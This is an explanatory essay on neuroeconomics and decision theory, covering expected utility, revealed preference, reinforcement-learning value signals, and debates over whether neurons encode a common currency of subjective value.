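# Does the Brain Choose by Computing a Learned Utility Function?

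## The basic ideas of utility, value and choice

Neuroeconomics, which took shape in the 2000s, combines economics, psychology and neuroscience to explain how people and animals make decisions. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, one of its central questions has been whether the brain contains signals that track how good each option is for the chooser. Economists had long described choice as if people assigned a number to every option and picked the highest. Many neuroscientists now think that something close to this literally happens in nerve cells. Others think the numbers are only part of the economist's description, and that the brain chooses without them at least most of the time.

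A woman setting out on a long walk under a grey sky decides to bring an umbrella. It will be a nuisance to carry if the day stays dry, but she will be glad of it if it rains. She may have weighed the chance of a soaking against the nuisance, measuring both on some internal scale of good and bad. Or she may have weighed nothing and picked it up because she does so on every grey morning. An observer would see the same act either way, so resolving the dispute depends on exact definitions and on experiments that measure more than the choice itself.

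### Utility and expected utility

A utility function is an assignment of numbers to outcomes in which preferred outcomes have higher numbers. When a person cannot tell which outcome an action will bring, the numbers have to do more work: the preferred action must have the higher *expected* utility, which is

EU(a) = Σ p(o|a) u(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* is a possible outcome, p(o|a) is the probability of that outcome if the person takes that action, and u(o) is the outcome's utility. The sum runs over all the outcomes, so expected utility is the average utility of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

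The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella and puts the chance of rain at 0.6. For her, staying dry but having to carry the umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, because the outcome is the same whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

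Suppose the three utilities are 4, 2 and 8 instead. Free hands are still best and getting wet is still worst, but taking the umbrella now gives 4 and leaving it gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it at home. Her choice changed even though the ranking of outcomes stayed the same. Choices under risk therefore depend on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. Economists call a utility function *ordinal* if only the order of its numbers carries information, and *cardinal* if the gaps do as well.

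Utility differs from money, as Daniel Bernoulli illustrated in 1738 with a lottery ticket that gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man would be sensible to pay 9,000 ducats for it and a pauper would not, although the prizes and odds are the same for both. Bernoulli concluded that each further ducat is worth less to someone who already has many. Most decision theorists today treat utility as a measure of preference rather than pleasure, and the preferences can be entirely unselfish.

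### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

If utility measures preference, there should be a way to get from a person's preferences to the numbers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied one in 1944. They considered preferences among lotteries, meaning options that yield outcomes with known probabilities, and laid down four conditions:

- Completeness: faced with any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
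- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in preference, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, this stays true when the person faces each of them as part of a lottery, with the same probability and with the same third outcome making up the rest.

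Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences meet these conditions exactly when some utility function has a higher expected value for whichever of two lotteries the person prefers. Continuity allows the preferences to be represented on a numerical scale, and independence makes a lottery's utility linear in its probabilities.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example of how utilities can be measured from choices. Someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. They are offered a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds are adjusted until they are indifferent. If this happens when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, and Amsterdam is assigned a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, then Bangkok has the same utility as the lottery, 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1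 = 3/4. Someone who would give up Bangkok for a lottery with only a 1/10 chance of Cardiff must consider Bangkok hardly better than Amsterdam.

Independence matters when the same traveller is offered a coin flip between Bangkok and Amsterdam. Bangkok is as good as the 3/4 lottery, so by independence, replacing Bangkok with that lottery makes the gamble no better or worse. The traveller now has a 3/8 chance of Cardiff (half of 3/4) and otherwise gets Amsterdam. This assumes that people value a lottery over lotteries the same as a single lottery with the same overall probabilities. The gamble's utility is therefore 3/8, which matches the formula, 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 0 = 3/8. If the replacement could change how much the traveller liked the gamble, averaging the utilities would give the wrong answer. People violate independence in some well-known cases.

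Setting Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam is at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok is at 4, still three quarters of the way up. Each new number is four times the old one plus one, or u′ = 4u + 1, and any rescaling of this kind, with a positive multiplier, leaves every choice unchanged. For example, Bangkok beats a coin flip between the other two cities by 3/4 to 1/2 on the old scale and by 4 to 3 on the new one. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. The second scale doesn't show that Cardiff is five times as good as Amsterdam, since Amsterdam's utility is 0 on the first. Rescaling does preserve the relative sizes of gaps, so the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on either scale. Because the scale is arbitrary, one traveller's 3/4 can't be compared with another's. Both might give identical answers to every question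 about lotteries while one finds Cardiff a dream come true and the other finds it merely tolerable.

The theorem concerns the pattern of a person's preferences, not the process that produces them. Maximizing expected utility means choosing certain acts, and a person can choose them without calculating anything, though Schwarz warns in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* that this is commonly misread. Calculation takes time and effort, so a walker at a fork will generally do better to take the better path at once than to work out which it is. Habits such as brushing one's teeth in the morning take almost no thought and may still lead to the best available act. Economists can therefore use utility as an *as-if model*, which predicts choices without claiming that its quantities exist inside the chooser. Milton Friedman defended such models on these grounds in 1953.

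### Revealed preference and GARP

The holiday method relies on asking people about imaginary lotteries, but Paul Samuelson had shown in 1938 that economists could study rational choice from behaviour alone. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much. If the other bundle was cheaper, and she always likes having more, she reveals that she strictly prefers the first, because she could have bought the cheaper bundle and added something to it.

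Suppose a shopper has $10 a week for juice and chips. In week 1, a juice costs $1 and a bag of chips costs $2, and she buys 2 juices and 4 bags of chips. In week 2, the prices are swapped, and she buys 4 juices and 2 bags of chips.

| Bundle | Cost at week 1 prices | Cost at week 2 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 juices, 4 chips (bought in week 1) | $10 | $8 |
| 4 juices, 2 chips (bought in week 2) | $8 | $10 |

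In week 1 she could have bought the second bundle and had $2 left over, enough for another bag of chips. She chose the first bundle instead, so it must have more utility for her than the second. In week 2 she could have bought the first bundle and had $2 left over, but she chose the second, so by the same reasoning the second must have more utility than the first. No utility function can satisfy both conditions.

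The *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, rules out contradictions of this kind. It forbids any chain, however long, in which a shopper reveals that she likes bundle 1 at least as much as bundle 2, bundle 2 at least as much as bundle 3, and so on to the last bundle, while also revealing that she strictly prefers the last to the first. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys a theorem that Sydney Afriat published in 1967, which shows that a set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous and strictly increasing utility function fits all of them. The theorem requires an increasing function, meaning that more is better, because a function that gives every bundle the same number would fit any purchases.

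Afriat's theorem also comes with a recipe. For each purchase *t*, at prices p_t, one looks for a utility number u_t and a positive number λ_t, roughly the worth of an extra dollar at that moment, such that for every other purchase *s*

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t × (cost of bundle s at prices p_t − cost of bundle t at prices p_t)

For the juice and chips, this requires u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive. When suitable numbers exist, a computer can find them quickly, and the economist can build a complete utility function from them. None of this uses any information about the shopper's thoughts, so a fitted utility function is, by itself, weak evidence that anything like it exists in her head. The function is also only ordinal, because we can't infer the sizes of the differences in utility from purchases made without risk.

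In the shopping example, her tastes may have changed between the two weeks. Experimenters avoid this problem by collecting all the choices in one sitting. Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001), in *GARP for Kids*, gave schoolchildren and students eleven lists of bundles of chips and juice and asked them to circle their favourite on each. The experimenters then picked one list and handed over the bundle circled on it, so any choice could be the one that counted.

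### From utility to subjective value

Neither the axioms nor GARP refers to the brain. Neuroscientists who look for a physical counterpart to utility usually call it *subjective value*, the proposed quantity in the brain that reflects how good an option is for this chooser now. *The Emerging Standard Neurobiological Model of Decision Making* (Wu and Glimcher, 2018) explains why the field needs a separate term. Neurons communicate by brief electrical pulses, and a firing rate in pulses per second has a true zero and a fixed unit. Utility has neither, as the holiday example showed. A firing rate therefore cannot be utility itself, so researchers look for firing rates that rise linearly with utility, or at least increase whenever it does.

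Most versions of the idea also include a *common currency*, a single scale on which the brain compares unlike goods such as food, money and safety by how much each is worth, not only by rank. Someone choosing between an apple and an hour's sleep needs some way to compare them, and a shared scale would provide one. Much of the dispute is about whether the brain needs such a scale.

### Reward, value and policy

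If the brain holds values, it must have learned many of them from experience. The leading account of how it does so comes from *reinforcement learning*, a theory that grew out of the psychology of animal learning. In the 1980s, computer scientists developed it into methods for machines that learn by trial and error. The theory divides a task into situations, or *states*. *Reward* is the worth of a single outcome, such as a sip of juice. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the sum of the rewards the learner can expect from that state onwards, with later rewards counting for less.

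The learner starts with poor estimates of these values and corrects them by means of the *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward that the learner had predicted. On moving from state s to the next state s′ and receiving reward r, the error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards lying further ahead. The learner then adds a fraction α of the error, the learning rate, to the old estimate: V(s) becomes V(s) + αδ.

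Suppose a monkey sees a light, then hears a tone, then gets a drop of juice with a reward of 1. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5, and let every value start at 0. On the first trial the tone has no value yet, so the error δ in moving from the light to the tone is 0. Then the juice arrives and the trial ends, which gives δ = 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of the tone rises to 0.5. On the second trial, moving from the light to the tone therefore gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and the value of the light rises to 0.225. The light has gained value although juice has never come straight after it. After many trials the value of the tone settles at 1 and that of the light at 0.9, and the juice no longer produces an error. If the experimenter then withholds the juice, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

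In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that many midbrain neurons that release the chemical dopamine behave very much like δ. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, put the share at 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine cells in those monkey experiments. The cells fired more at an unexpected reward or at a cue that predicted one. They did not react to a fully expected reward, and they fired less when that reward did not come. Researchers have repeated the finding across tasks and species, though Dudhabhate and Costa also describe dopamine signals that the standard equation does not explain, and they expect the theory to be heavily revised or abandoned.

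Economists and learning theorists use the word "value" for different things. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, point out that the economic value of an orange corresponds to reward in the equation above, r, and not to V, which adds up all the rewards still to come. r and V are connected, because rewards of different kinds can be added together only if they are already in a common unit. But evidence that an animal has learned V does not show that its rewards have the consistency that economists require of a utility function.

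Values help a learner only if they affect what it does. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as a 90% chance of taking an umbrella on a grey morning. This rule doesn't include a value for staying dry. Many learning models have both values and a policy, and use the same prediction error to adjust them. *Nonhuman gamblers*, a review of gambling research in animals and robots, describes how a better result than expected raises the predicted value and makes the action that led to it more likely. Other algorithms adjust the policy directly and never estimate a value. An animal that learned this way could behave sensibly without estimating what its options are worth.

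### Model-based and model-free choice

Reinforcement learning also distinguishes two ways of choosing. *Model-free* choice uses stored results of past experience. The walker has been glad of her umbrella on grey days, so taking it has acquired a high value or become a strong habit, and she does it again. *Model-based* choice works out consequences from a model of the world: grey sky, so probably rain, so wet clothes, which she dislikes. *Orbitofrontal cortex supports behavior and learning using inferred but not cached values* (Jones, Esber and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes values that the brain has cached from those it infers on the fly. The two methods can lead to different choices when circumstances change. If the walker learns that her route now runs under cover, she can use a model to see at once that she doesn't need the umbrella. If she relies on stored results, she will keep taking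 it until she has carried it for nothing a few times. Experimenters test for this difference with the *devaluation test*. They make an outcome less desirable, for instance by letting a rat eat its fill of the food that a lever delivers, and then see whether the rat presses less before it has had any chance to learn from new experience. Schwarz calculates that a complete model of just fifty independent yes-or-no facts would have to cover more than a quadrillion possible worlds, so any model that a brain uses must be drastically simplified.

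### Where researchers look, and how

Four parts of the brain come up repeatedly. The *orbitofrontal cortex*, or OFC, lies at the base of the frontal lobes, behind the eyes. It is the main candidate for representing utility. According to what *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* calls the value theory, it represents the values of options for use in decisions. Next to it, towards the midline, is the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, note that some papers use the two names for the same area, which makes results harder to compare. The ventral striatum lies deeper in the brain and receives dense input from the fourth part, the dopamine neurons of the midbrain.

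Researchers record from single neurons by placing fine electrodes in the brain, mostly in animals, and counting each cell's electrical pulses. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) works in healthy people without surgery, but it measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of the combined activity of many thousands of cells. Either method can show that a signal rises and falls with value, but this doesn't establish that the choice depends on the signal, since attention also tends to rise with value. To test whether it does, researchers inactivate a region with a drug or light, or stimulate it with current, and see whether choices change. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* reports that stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) can bias choices, while studies that silenced or damaged it have given conflicting results.

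### Four views

Researchers who accept most of these definitions and many of these findings still disagree about what happens when the walker reaches for her umbrella. Some hold that neurons encode the subjective value of each option in a common currency, and that the brain chooses by comparing those signals. Others, closer to reinforcement learning, hold that the brain learns how good outcomes are, uses a simplified model of the world to predict what each action will bring, and takes the action with the highest expected value. Many economists use utility only to describe consistent behaviour and make no claim about what happens in the brain. Hayden and Niv, among others, argue that the brain usually chooses without computing value, relying instead on learned policies or on *heuristics*, short decision procedures that use only part of the information.

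## The view that neurons encode and compare utility

Paul Glimcher, a neuroscientist at New York University, takes the economists' description of choice literally. Samuelson's work had shown that people who choose consistently behave as if they had a number for every option and took the highest. In Wu and Glimcher's account, people behave this way because their brains encode these numbers as firing rates and select the option with the highest rate. Unlike an as-if model, this claim is false if no neurons work this way.

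Wu and Glimcher define subjective value as a firing rate between 0 and 1,000 pulses per second, the range that a nerve cell can produce. They attribute choice to two networks. A valuation network learns and stores what things are worth, and a choice network compares the options available at the moment. In the choice network, cells representing different options compete by suppressing one another until the most active group wins. The two networks are densely connected in both directions, so the division between them is only approximate.

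Firing rates have a fixed zero and unit, which utility lacks, but the value they encode does not necessarily share them. Some cells fire at a steady background rate when nothing is on offer, so an option that evokes no pulses might be worse than getting nothing. And if a woman's cells fire faster for chocolate than her brother's do, she does not necessarily want it more than he does.

Firing rates are also noisy, so the theory can predict mistakes. If an apple evokes 30 pulses per second on average and a pear 28, random variation will sometimes put the pear ahead. If the pear evokes only 10, this will almost never happen. An ordinary utility function implies that the chooser always takes the apple, so Wu and Glimcher consider subjective value closer to what economists call random utility models, in which an option's utility varies from one occasion to the next.

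Unlike utility theory, the theory also applies to people whose choices fit no utility function. On Glimcher's view, neural firing rates still caused the purchases of the shopper whose choices of juice and chips violated GARP. Subjective value should therefore predict choices, at least probabilistically, whether or not they are consistent. This also means that finding subjective value in someone's brain would not show that their choices fit a utility function.

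Wu and Glimcher suggest a physical reason why, as Bernoulli observed, each additional ducat is worth less than the last. As the concentration of sugar rises, the senses respond more strongly, but by smaller and smaller amounts, along a curve much like a typical utility function. Some of the diminishing value of goods may come from this early stage of perception. The economists Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, now describe utility as something the human brain implements.

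### The good-based model

Utility functions assign numbers to outcomes, but a brain must also move a hand or an eye to obtain them. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa, a neuroscientist at Washington University in St. Louis, holds that the brain first decides between goods and only then works out how to move. On his *good-based model*, a diner choosing between soup and salad goes through five stages:

1. Attributes: her brain registers whatever affects the worth of each dish, such as its flavour, the size of the portion, the price and the wait.
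2. Offer values: cells in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) combine the attributes of the soup into one value, and other cells do the same for the salad.
3. Comparison: a circuit compares the two values. Padoa-Schioppa and Conen (2017), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex*, place this circuit within the OFC itself.
4. Chosen good: some cells now signal which dish has won, and others signal how much it is worth.
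5. Action: other parts of the brain turn "soup" into a movement, such as pointing at the menu or speaking to the waiter.

The brain computes these values at the moment of choice, so the diner can value a dish she has never ordered. It also computes the value of each dish independently of the other. If the soup gets a 6, the salad a 4 and the pie a 3, whatever else is on the menu, she will prefer soup to salad, salad to pie, and soup to pie. The model thus explains why choices should be transitive, apart from noise. If the value of a dish changed with the alternatives, her choices might not be transitive.

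Padoa-Schioppa also argues that separating choosing from moving is efficient because it breaks one complicated problem into two simpler ones. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) builds a model from the same groups of OFC cells, though it notes that researchers are still working out which tasks the OFC and its neighbouring regions each perform.

### An example with two juices

To derive the theory's predictions about individual cells, experimenters usually start with behaviour. As *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* explains, they infer the relative values of juices from an animal's choices, then use those values to interpret the activity of its cells.

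Suppose a monkey chooses between one drop of grape juice and various amounts of apple juice. It nearly always takes the grape juice when the alternative is one or two drops of apple, and nearly always takes the apple when there are four drops or more. At three drops, its *indifference point*, it chooses each about half the time. This implies that one drop of grape has a value of 3, measured in drops of apple.

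Suppose that every value cell fires at 5 pulses per second for a value of zero, plus 2 more pulses per second for each unit of value. These rates are invented, but the good-based model predicts this pattern.

| Offer | Values | Usual choice | Cell for the value of the grape offer | Cell for the value of the apple offer | Cell for the value of the chosen juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grape or 2 apple | 3 and 2 | Grape | 11 | 9 | 11 |
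| 1 grape or 6 apple | 3 and 6 | Apple | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| 2 grape or 3 apple | 6 and 3 | Grape | 17 | 11 | 17 |

The cell for the grape offer fires at 11 in both of the first two rows because one drop of grape is worth the same whatever the alternative. The cell for the chosen juice fires at 17 both when the monkey takes six drops of apple and when it takes two drops of grape. A cell that responded to the amount of liquid would fire much more for the six drops. Suppose that on another day the monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape and only two of apple. Two drops of grape are then worth 4, so the cell for the chosen juice should fire at 13 for them and still at 17 for six drops of apple. An experimenter can therefore test whether the cell's firing depends on the monkey's preferences or only on the type and amount of juice.

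The monkey's choices support the prediction that equally good options produce equal firing rates, but not the prediction that the rates rise in a straight line with the amount of juice. If we square all the values, the monkey makes the same choices and has the same indifference point, since 9 is greater than 4 just as 3 is greater than 2. Two drops of grape and six of apple are still equal, at 36 each, but the firing rates no longer rise in a straight line. The straight line is therefore an additional hypothesis about the brain, and only recordings can support it.

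### Goods or actions?

Glimcher's early work suggested that the brain assigns values to actions. In 1999 he and Michael Platt reported that when monkeys chose juice by moving their eyes, activity in a brain area that helps direct gaze rose with the size and probability of the reward. Each cell in this area responds to its own part of the visual field, so the brain seemed to be comparing the value of looking left with that of looking right. On this *action-based model*, the diner's brain would compare the value of pointing at the soup with that of pointing at the salad.

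Later work by Glimcher and Michael Dorris indicated that the values in this area are relative, so the signal for a leftward look depends on what a rightward look would bring. Relative values are useful for choosing between options, but a utility function gives an option the same number whatever else is available. Wu and Glimcher's two networks could reconcile the findings, with stable values in the valuation network and signals that depend on the current options in the choice network.

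Petracca (2022), in *The utility of goods or actions?*, assesses the dispute. Most neuroeconomists think the good-based model is winning, mainly because of recordings from the OFC, where value signals hardly depend on where a good is or how the animal must move to get it. Glimcher has accepted the gist of the model, though he thinks a decision may begin as a comparison of goods and end as a comparison of actions. Padoa-Schioppa would count neural activity as evidence for the rival model if it were truly motor, varied with subjective value, and did not result from a decision already made. He finds the existing evidence inconclusive at best. His opponents reply that the brain starts to plan movements before it has finished deciding, so motor activity need not be a consequence of the decision.

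Effort is a hard case for the good-based model. An apple at the top of a tree takes more effort to get than one on the ground, and the difference lies entirely in the action. Either the brain counts the effort against the plan to climb, or it treats "apple that takes a climb" as a less valuable good. Cai and Padoa-Schioppa (2019), in *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs*, examined these possibilities by varying how far monkeys had to move their eyes, and concluded that the animals still decided between goods. They acknowledged that the result depends on separating the choice from the movement, which usually can't be done outside the laboratory.

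Petracca builds his main objection on this limitation. Someone choosing between two wines can pick one from a list, or can take the bottles in her hands, read the labels and hold them up to the light. The goods are the same, but in the second case she acts throughout the decision. Petracca prefers the neuroscientist Paul Cisek's *distributed consensus model*, in which the brain represents goods and possible actions in parallel. Each representation biases the other, and the decision ends when they converge on the same option. If one option is more desirable but harder to reach, the process can stall until some further influence breaks the tie.

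Petracca also objects to Padoa-Schioppa's proposal to define economic choice by its neural mechanism, as choice between goods. The definition might include choosing from a wine list but exclude choosing between bottles in the hand, and no economist would have a reason to draw that distinction. The objection is persuasive about scope, but it is weaker against the good-based model as an account of choices from a menu, which most of the experiments study. The dispute doesn't challenge the realist position, since everyone in it assumes that the brain represents value and disagrees only about what the value is attached to.

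### The "How else?" argument

People constantly trade food against money and safety against leisure, and it is hard to see how they could do this without measuring all of them in the same unit. Chandra Sripada, who works in psychiatry and philosophy at the University of Michigan, calls this long-standing argument for a common currency "How else?". *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) presents it as one of several reasons to believe the brain uses one.

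Some researchers argue that the brain must encode and compare utility to make orderly choices. *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims* (Spurrett, 2014) discusses a 1996 experiment in which Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover let rats choose between a sugar solution and electrical stimulation of the brain's reward pathways. The rats took account of what they gave up by choosing one reward over the other, and they valued the two together at roughly the sum of their separate values. Shizgal and Conover concluded that orderly choice is possible only if the brain represents the utility of all competing rewards on a single dimension.

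Padoa-Schioppa (2015), in *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice*, similarly argues that the brain can compare flavours only by computing their subjective values. He was replying to a proposal that a chooser could look only at the attribute on which two options differ most. This might work for probabilities, because one probability can be larger than another, but apple flavour is neither larger nor smaller than orange flavour.

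"Only" is too strong, because a brain could store the rule that one drop of grape is worth three drops of apple without storing a value for either. But n goods make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a brain that stored an exchange rate for each pair would need 10 rates for 5 goods and 4,950 for 100. With a common scale, it would need one value per good. If one of the hundred goods stopped being nourishing, the brain would have to revise 99 rates instead of one value. It would need even more rates if they depended on amounts, as they do when each further helping is worth less. Twenty goods in ten amounts each give 200 options to value, but 19,000 comparisons between an amount of one good and an amount of another.

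Separate rules can also contradict one another. Suppose someone will swap two cherries for a banana, two bananas for an apple, and an apple for three cherries. If she starts with four cherries, she can trade them for two bananas, the bananas for an apple, and the apple for three cherries, ending with one cherry fewer than she had. If she instead valued the fruits on a common scale, with a cherry worth 1 and a banana worth 2, an apple would be worth 4, and she would refuse to trade it for three cherries.

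The two designs also predict different behavior when an animal first meets a new pair of options. Suppose a monkey treats one drop of grape as equal to three of apple, and one drop of apple as equal to two of water. If it has a scale, it should treat one drop of grape as equal to six of water the first time it chooses between them. If it has only pairwise rules, it has no basis for that choice until it learns a rule for grape and water.

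These are good reasons to doubt that brains rely on long lists of pairwise rules, but weaker reasons to believe in a common currency. A brain could, for example, keep one ranking of all 200 options. The ranking would be as short as the list of values, would never produce a circle of preferences, and would give the right answer for grape and water. But it would contain no magnitudes, so it would not be a common currency. Magnitudes become necessary with risk, as when the walker's choice about her umbrella changed although her ranking of outcomes did not. They are also necessary for learning from reward prediction errors, since subtracting one rank from another does not give a meaningful error. The best support for a common currency therefore comes from gambling and learning, rather than from simple choices between apples and oranges, which a ranking could explain.

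Fixed priorities need even less computation. One kind of sea slug eats almost any animal matter it meets, but while laying eggs it releases a hormone that stops it from eating, so it avoids eating its own eggs without having to assign them a value. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, points out the drawback of this arrangement: an animal that always puts one good above another cannot give up a little of the first for a great deal of the second. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, propose that people compare options only with respect to particular "covering values", which may reflect their goals or current state. A person might compare two meals by how filling they are when hungry, and by how healthy they are on another day, without using a universal scale for either comparison.

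Efficiency alone does not show which of these designs a brain uses. Spurrett thinks that many animals do represent values, but he claims only that a system of values *could* make selecting actions more efficient. Evolution will favour such a system when its benefits outweigh the resources needed to build and run it, and when it can evolve from what the animal already has. He adds that no known organism represents expected utilities completely and consistently. An omnivore might have finely graded values for foods but switch from feeding to flight whenever danger passes a threshold. Nerve cells also save capacity by encoding quantities relative to a shifting baseline, which distorts the values they carry. The need for economy that favours a common scale can therefore also make it incomplete and inaccurate.

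### Sripada's restatement

Sripada accepts that the simplest version of the common currency view, in which a chooser always calculates the value of every option at the time of decision, faces serious problems. He defends a broader version, in which the brain still places its options on a single scale but may reach a value in many ways. For example, it can value an option's attributes separately and then combine them, or treat a certain level of hydration as best and any departure from it as worse. On this view, the currency doesn't have to be a feeling of pleasure. Sripada also draws three distinctions about where the currency operates and what it is.

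Sripada distinguishes a *decision-phase* currency, which operates while someone is choosing, from a *learning-phase* currency, which shapes what they will do later. Suppose a cook tries several routes through a kitchen, and her brain strengthens each habit according to the total reward that followed, counting saved time and avoided burns in the same unit. When she next carries a hot pan, she follows the strongest habit without consulting any values. Sripada therefore argues that learning a policy still depends on value.

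An *options-level* currency measures the value of the options a person might choose, and a *meta-level* currency measures the value of the brain systems that guide the choice. Suppose that a model-based system gives option A a value of 12 and option B a value of 4, while a habit system outputs only "do B". The brain can't directly compare "12" with "do B", but it could use each system's past accuracy, speed and required mental effort to estimate how much it gains by relying on that system, and then follow the better one. Sripada makes a similar argument about how people select heuristics.

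He cites experiments by Wouter Kool, Samuel Gershman and Fiery Cushman as evidence for meta-level valuation. Larger rewards for accuracy made people rely more on model-based choice, but only in tasks where planning improved their results. If people simply thought harder whenever more was at stake, they would have relied more on it in both kinds of task. The result supports the idea that people weigh the benefits of planning against the effort, though they could compare two strategies this way without having a common scale for food and safety.

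An *axiomatic* currency is the economists' utility function, which summarizes a consistent set of preferences without explaining what causes them. A *mechanistic* currency is a quantity in the brain that produces preferences. Those preferences can be inconsistent, because attention, memory and noise all affect how the brain arrives at a value. Sripada uses this distinction to reconcile a common currency with context effects.

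These distinctions extend the view to far more behaviour, and critics complain that nothing could refute it. Sripada answers that the view consists of specific hypotheses about learning, comparison and the selection of strategies, and that it would be false if evidence overturned all or most of them. He adds that it fails in any domain where the brain uses fixed rules or rankings. He grants that the evidence on how people select systems and heuristics is not decisive.

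The broader version is easier to defend partly because it requires less to be true of any single choice. Glimcher and Padoa-Schioppa both hold that the brain compares the values of the options when it makes a choice. If the cook's brain used value only while she was learning, their account is wrong about how she carries the pan, but Sripada would still count her as having a common currency.

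## The view that the brain learns utilities and plans with a simplified model of the world

Padoa-Schioppa's diner chooses between dishes already on the menu. Many other decisions concern outcomes several steps away, so the person deciding has to work out what each step will lead to. The second account of utility in the brain, which is closer to reinforcement learning, starts from these decisions and holds that the brain learns how good outcomes are and plans with a simplified model of the world.

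The idea has a following outside neuroscience. On LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, Muehlhauser (2012), in *The Human’s Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, summarized research on how the brain values actions. A reader called Jandila described the model-based part as a hazy calculation of expected value that uses simplified models of the world, and added: "It's a utility function, basically, as implemented by brain." As a formula, the calculation would be

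value(a) = Σ p̂(o|a) r̂(o)

Here p̂(o|a) is the brain's estimate of the probability that action *a* leads to outcome *o*, and r̂(o) is its estimate of how good that outcome is. The sum runs only over the few outcomes in the model.

This has the same form as expected utility, but only r̂ corresponds to the utility function, and the rest is a procedure for acting on it. Another reader of Muehlhauser's post pointed out that several procedures could act on the same utility function, or one procedure could act on several utility functions. The view therefore claims both that the brain contains something like r̂ and that it combines r̂ with probabilities when it chooses.

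### What the brain might learn

A rat that presses a lever for water could have learned any of three things:

- The reward function: how good a drink of water is.
- The model: a press brings water eight times out of ten.
- The derived values: a press is worth 8.

Standard reinforcement learning takes the reward function as given. In Sripada's summary, the learner starts with a fixed list of basic aims, such as nourishment and safety, each with a weight, and uses experience to work out which actions serve them. A brain that worked this way would learn how to satisfy a utility function it already had, rather than learn the function itself. "Learned utility function" fits only if experience also changes the rewards, or if "utility" refers to the values the brain derives from them.

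The distinction affects behaviour when an animal's needs change. Suppose a thirsty rat can press a left lever, which delivers water on 80% of presses, or a right lever, which delivers a food pellet on 50%. While the rat is thirsty, water has a reward of 10 and a pellet 4. After long training, the experimenter lets the rat drink its fill, which reduces the reward of water to 1.

| Method and state | Left lever (water) | Right lever (food) | Choice |
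|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based, thirsty | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | Left |
| Cached, thirsty | 8 | 2 | Left |
| Model-based, after drinking | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | Right |
| Cached, after drinking | 8 | 2 | Left |

The model-based rat switches levers on its first press. The other rat has stored the number 8 but not the reason for it, so it keeps pressing for water it no longer wants. With a learning rate of 0.5, a drink worth 1 produces a prediction error of 1 − 8 = −7 and lowers the stored value to 4.5. A second drink lowers it to 2.75 and a third to about 1.9. The rat tries the other lever only after the third drink. A habit that contained no value could produce the same delay.

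The model-based rat can switch only if it knows what water is worth to an animal that isn't thirsty, and it may have to learn this from experience. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, a LessWrong post, describes experiments in which rats could press a lever for sugar-water or pull a chain for food pellets. When thirsty, rats strongly favoured the lever if they had previously drunk sugar-water while thirsty, but not if they had only tasted it while hungry. They apparently had to discover that sugar-water is especially good for a thirsty animal. In such cases the brain learns part of its reward function, and a planner whose reward function is out of date will make the same mistake as a rat with cached values.

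### Leaving things out of the model

The view also has to explain what the brain leaves out of its model. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call a simplified model of a task a *construal*. Someone dragging a coffee table across a living room might think about how the table will move and ignore the couch behind her. Her plan is perfect in the room as she has construed it, but in the real room she falls over the couch. Ho and colleagues score a construal *c* by its "value of representation":

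VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

Here π_c is the best plan according to the construal, and U(π_c) is the utility of following that plan in the real room, which includes the couch. C(c) is the mental effort the construal requires, which they set equal to the number of causes and effects it contains.

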